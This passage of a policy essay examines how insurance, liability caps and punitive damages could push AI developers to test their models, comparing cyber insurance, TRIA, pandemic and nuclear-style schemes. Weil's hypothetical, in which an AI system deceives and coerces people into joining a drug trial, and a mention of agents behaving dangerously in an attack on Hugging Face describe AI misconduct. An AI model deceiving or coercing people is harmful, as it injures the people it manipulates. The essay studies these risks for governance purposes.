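Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because companies didn't have to report most of them and preferred to keep them quiet. Past attacks were also a poor guide to later ones, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged customers' security mostly from long questionnaires, which missed important technical details. Better inspections might have driven customers to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often didn't get a lower premium.

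Insurers also struggled to learn which protections worked. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would similarly protect developers from lawsuits without making their AI models safer. In the model, testing saves a developer $5 million if its liability is capped and it has no insurance, but saves it nothing if it is insured at a premium that depends only on revenue.

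Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as two-step login for staff. Even a crude premium rises as a developer sells to more customers, so it discourages reckless growth. At $20,000 per deployer, adding 1,000 deployers would cost the developer another $20 million a year. But a premium that depends only on the number of deployers gives the developer no reason to test more. Trout cites the profitability of cyber insurance as evidence that crude pricing works, but insurers can profit by charging enough even if attacks haven't become rarer.

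The comparison with cyber insurance fits deployers better than developers. An insurer that collects $10,000 from a small business can't afford to send in engineers. One that collected $200 million from a frontier developer could easily spend $5 million examining its model, and would have only a handful of such customers. Trout adds that experts can attack a live model quite cheaply to look for weaknesses, whereas nobody can test a working reactor by causing a meltdown.

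An insurer would find it hard to tell whether testing had halved a model's risk of failure. A model with a 1% yearly chance of failure has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years without one, and a model with a 0.5% yearly chance has about a 95% chance. The insurer would therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a failure. It would have to judge the tests themselves, and experts don't yet agree on which tests matter most.

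Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report risks and incidents instead of relying on insurers to collect the information. They support California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI developers disclose their models' risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Halving a 1% annual chance of that penalty would save a developer an expected $5,000 a year, so any effect on developers' care has to come from the disclosures. Trout also supports disclosure and agrees that insurance needs help from public policy, but disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff mainly over whether insurers would use the information to demand better safety.

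Insurers that exclude AI have no reason to demand safety measures. CSIS calls insurance the most important practical regulator of AI use in the United States, but says it is "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a deployer from using AI at all, but it doesn't reward a developer for making a safer model.

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

None of these incentives works well for a loss that no developer or insurer could pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages against developers when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a loss. These damages would exceed the victim's loss to reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

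In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million. A developer that expected such judgments would take the risk of catastrophe into account, even though it could never pay for one.

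In this example, the developer still pays too little for the risk, because it owes the $2 billion only if an accident exposes the problem. If that happened once in every ten times a developer took the same risk, the expected payment would be $200 million each time, a tenth of the expected loss. To close the gap, the court would have to award $20 billion, or 2,000 times the ordinary damages. Weil acknowledges that courts already resist much smaller multiples and usually require proof of malice or recklessness, so legislation would probably be necessary.

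The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. A harder problem is that companies might work to prevent the small, revealing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and said damages should depend on how closely the two risks were linked.

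Weil would combine these damages with compulsory insurance, requiring more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not release a model unless it could buy the cover or raise enough money to do without it. Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a pattern for AI because it caps liability, leaving the public to bear the largest losses. A cap suits a scheme meant mainly to compensate victims, but it weakens the incentive to prevent those losses.

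The proposal adds little for the $20 billion failure, because the largest developers could pay for it directly. It matters more for extreme disasters, and it could be useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where the damage was limited but the agents' behaviour suggested a more serious danger.

### Repairing the designs

TRIA's method of recovering money would work much better if the developer of the failed model alone had to repay the $13.44 billion that TRIA's formula requires. Testing would then save that developer about $67 million a year. The government could also charge for the backstop in advance. The Congressional Budget Office notes that Australia's terrorism scheme buys private reinsurance for part of its cover, which gives the government an idea of the market price. The R Street Institute's *CBO confirms private insurers could take on way more terrorism risk*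 argues that risk-adjusted premiums would encourage both accurate pricing and better precautions. In an AI programme, the developer would have to pay at least part of the premium, or the price would affect only deployers.

A pandemic-style programme could let the government recover its payments from a developer whose negligence led to its model's withdrawal. Fixed payments would still give deployers reason to keep a backup. A nuclear-style pool could charge the developer at fault more than the others. If that developer paid the first $500 million and half of the remaining $19.5 billion, it would owe $10.25 billion, and testing would save it just over $51 million.

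These repairs could delay payments to deployers. Equal assessments don't require proof of whose model caused the loss, so the scheme can pay deployers fairly quickly. But a developer that could owe billions of dollars if its model is found responsible has every reason to dispute the cause and withhold its logs. The scheme could pay deployers first and settle the developers' shares afterwards, but it would still need the inspectors and records that certification requires.

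| Design | Who bears most of the $20 billion | Who has reason to check the developer | What the developer saves by testing, per year | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers' own insurance | Insurers and deployers | Deployers' insurers, from a distance | $5 million | Higher liability caps for failures that hit many users |
| Backstop like TRIA | Insurers and other commercial policyholders | Insurers, but less than without a backstop | About $5 million | A surcharge on the developer at fault, or a price based on risk |
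| Pandemic-style programme | Taxpayers | Almost nobody | $5 million or less | A right to sue negligent developers |
| Equal nuclear-style assessments | All frontier developers | The other developers | $22 million | A larger share for the developer at fault, and common safety standards |
| Compulsory cover priced by risk | The developer, through its premiums | An independent insurer | Up to $100 million | Access to the model and its test results |
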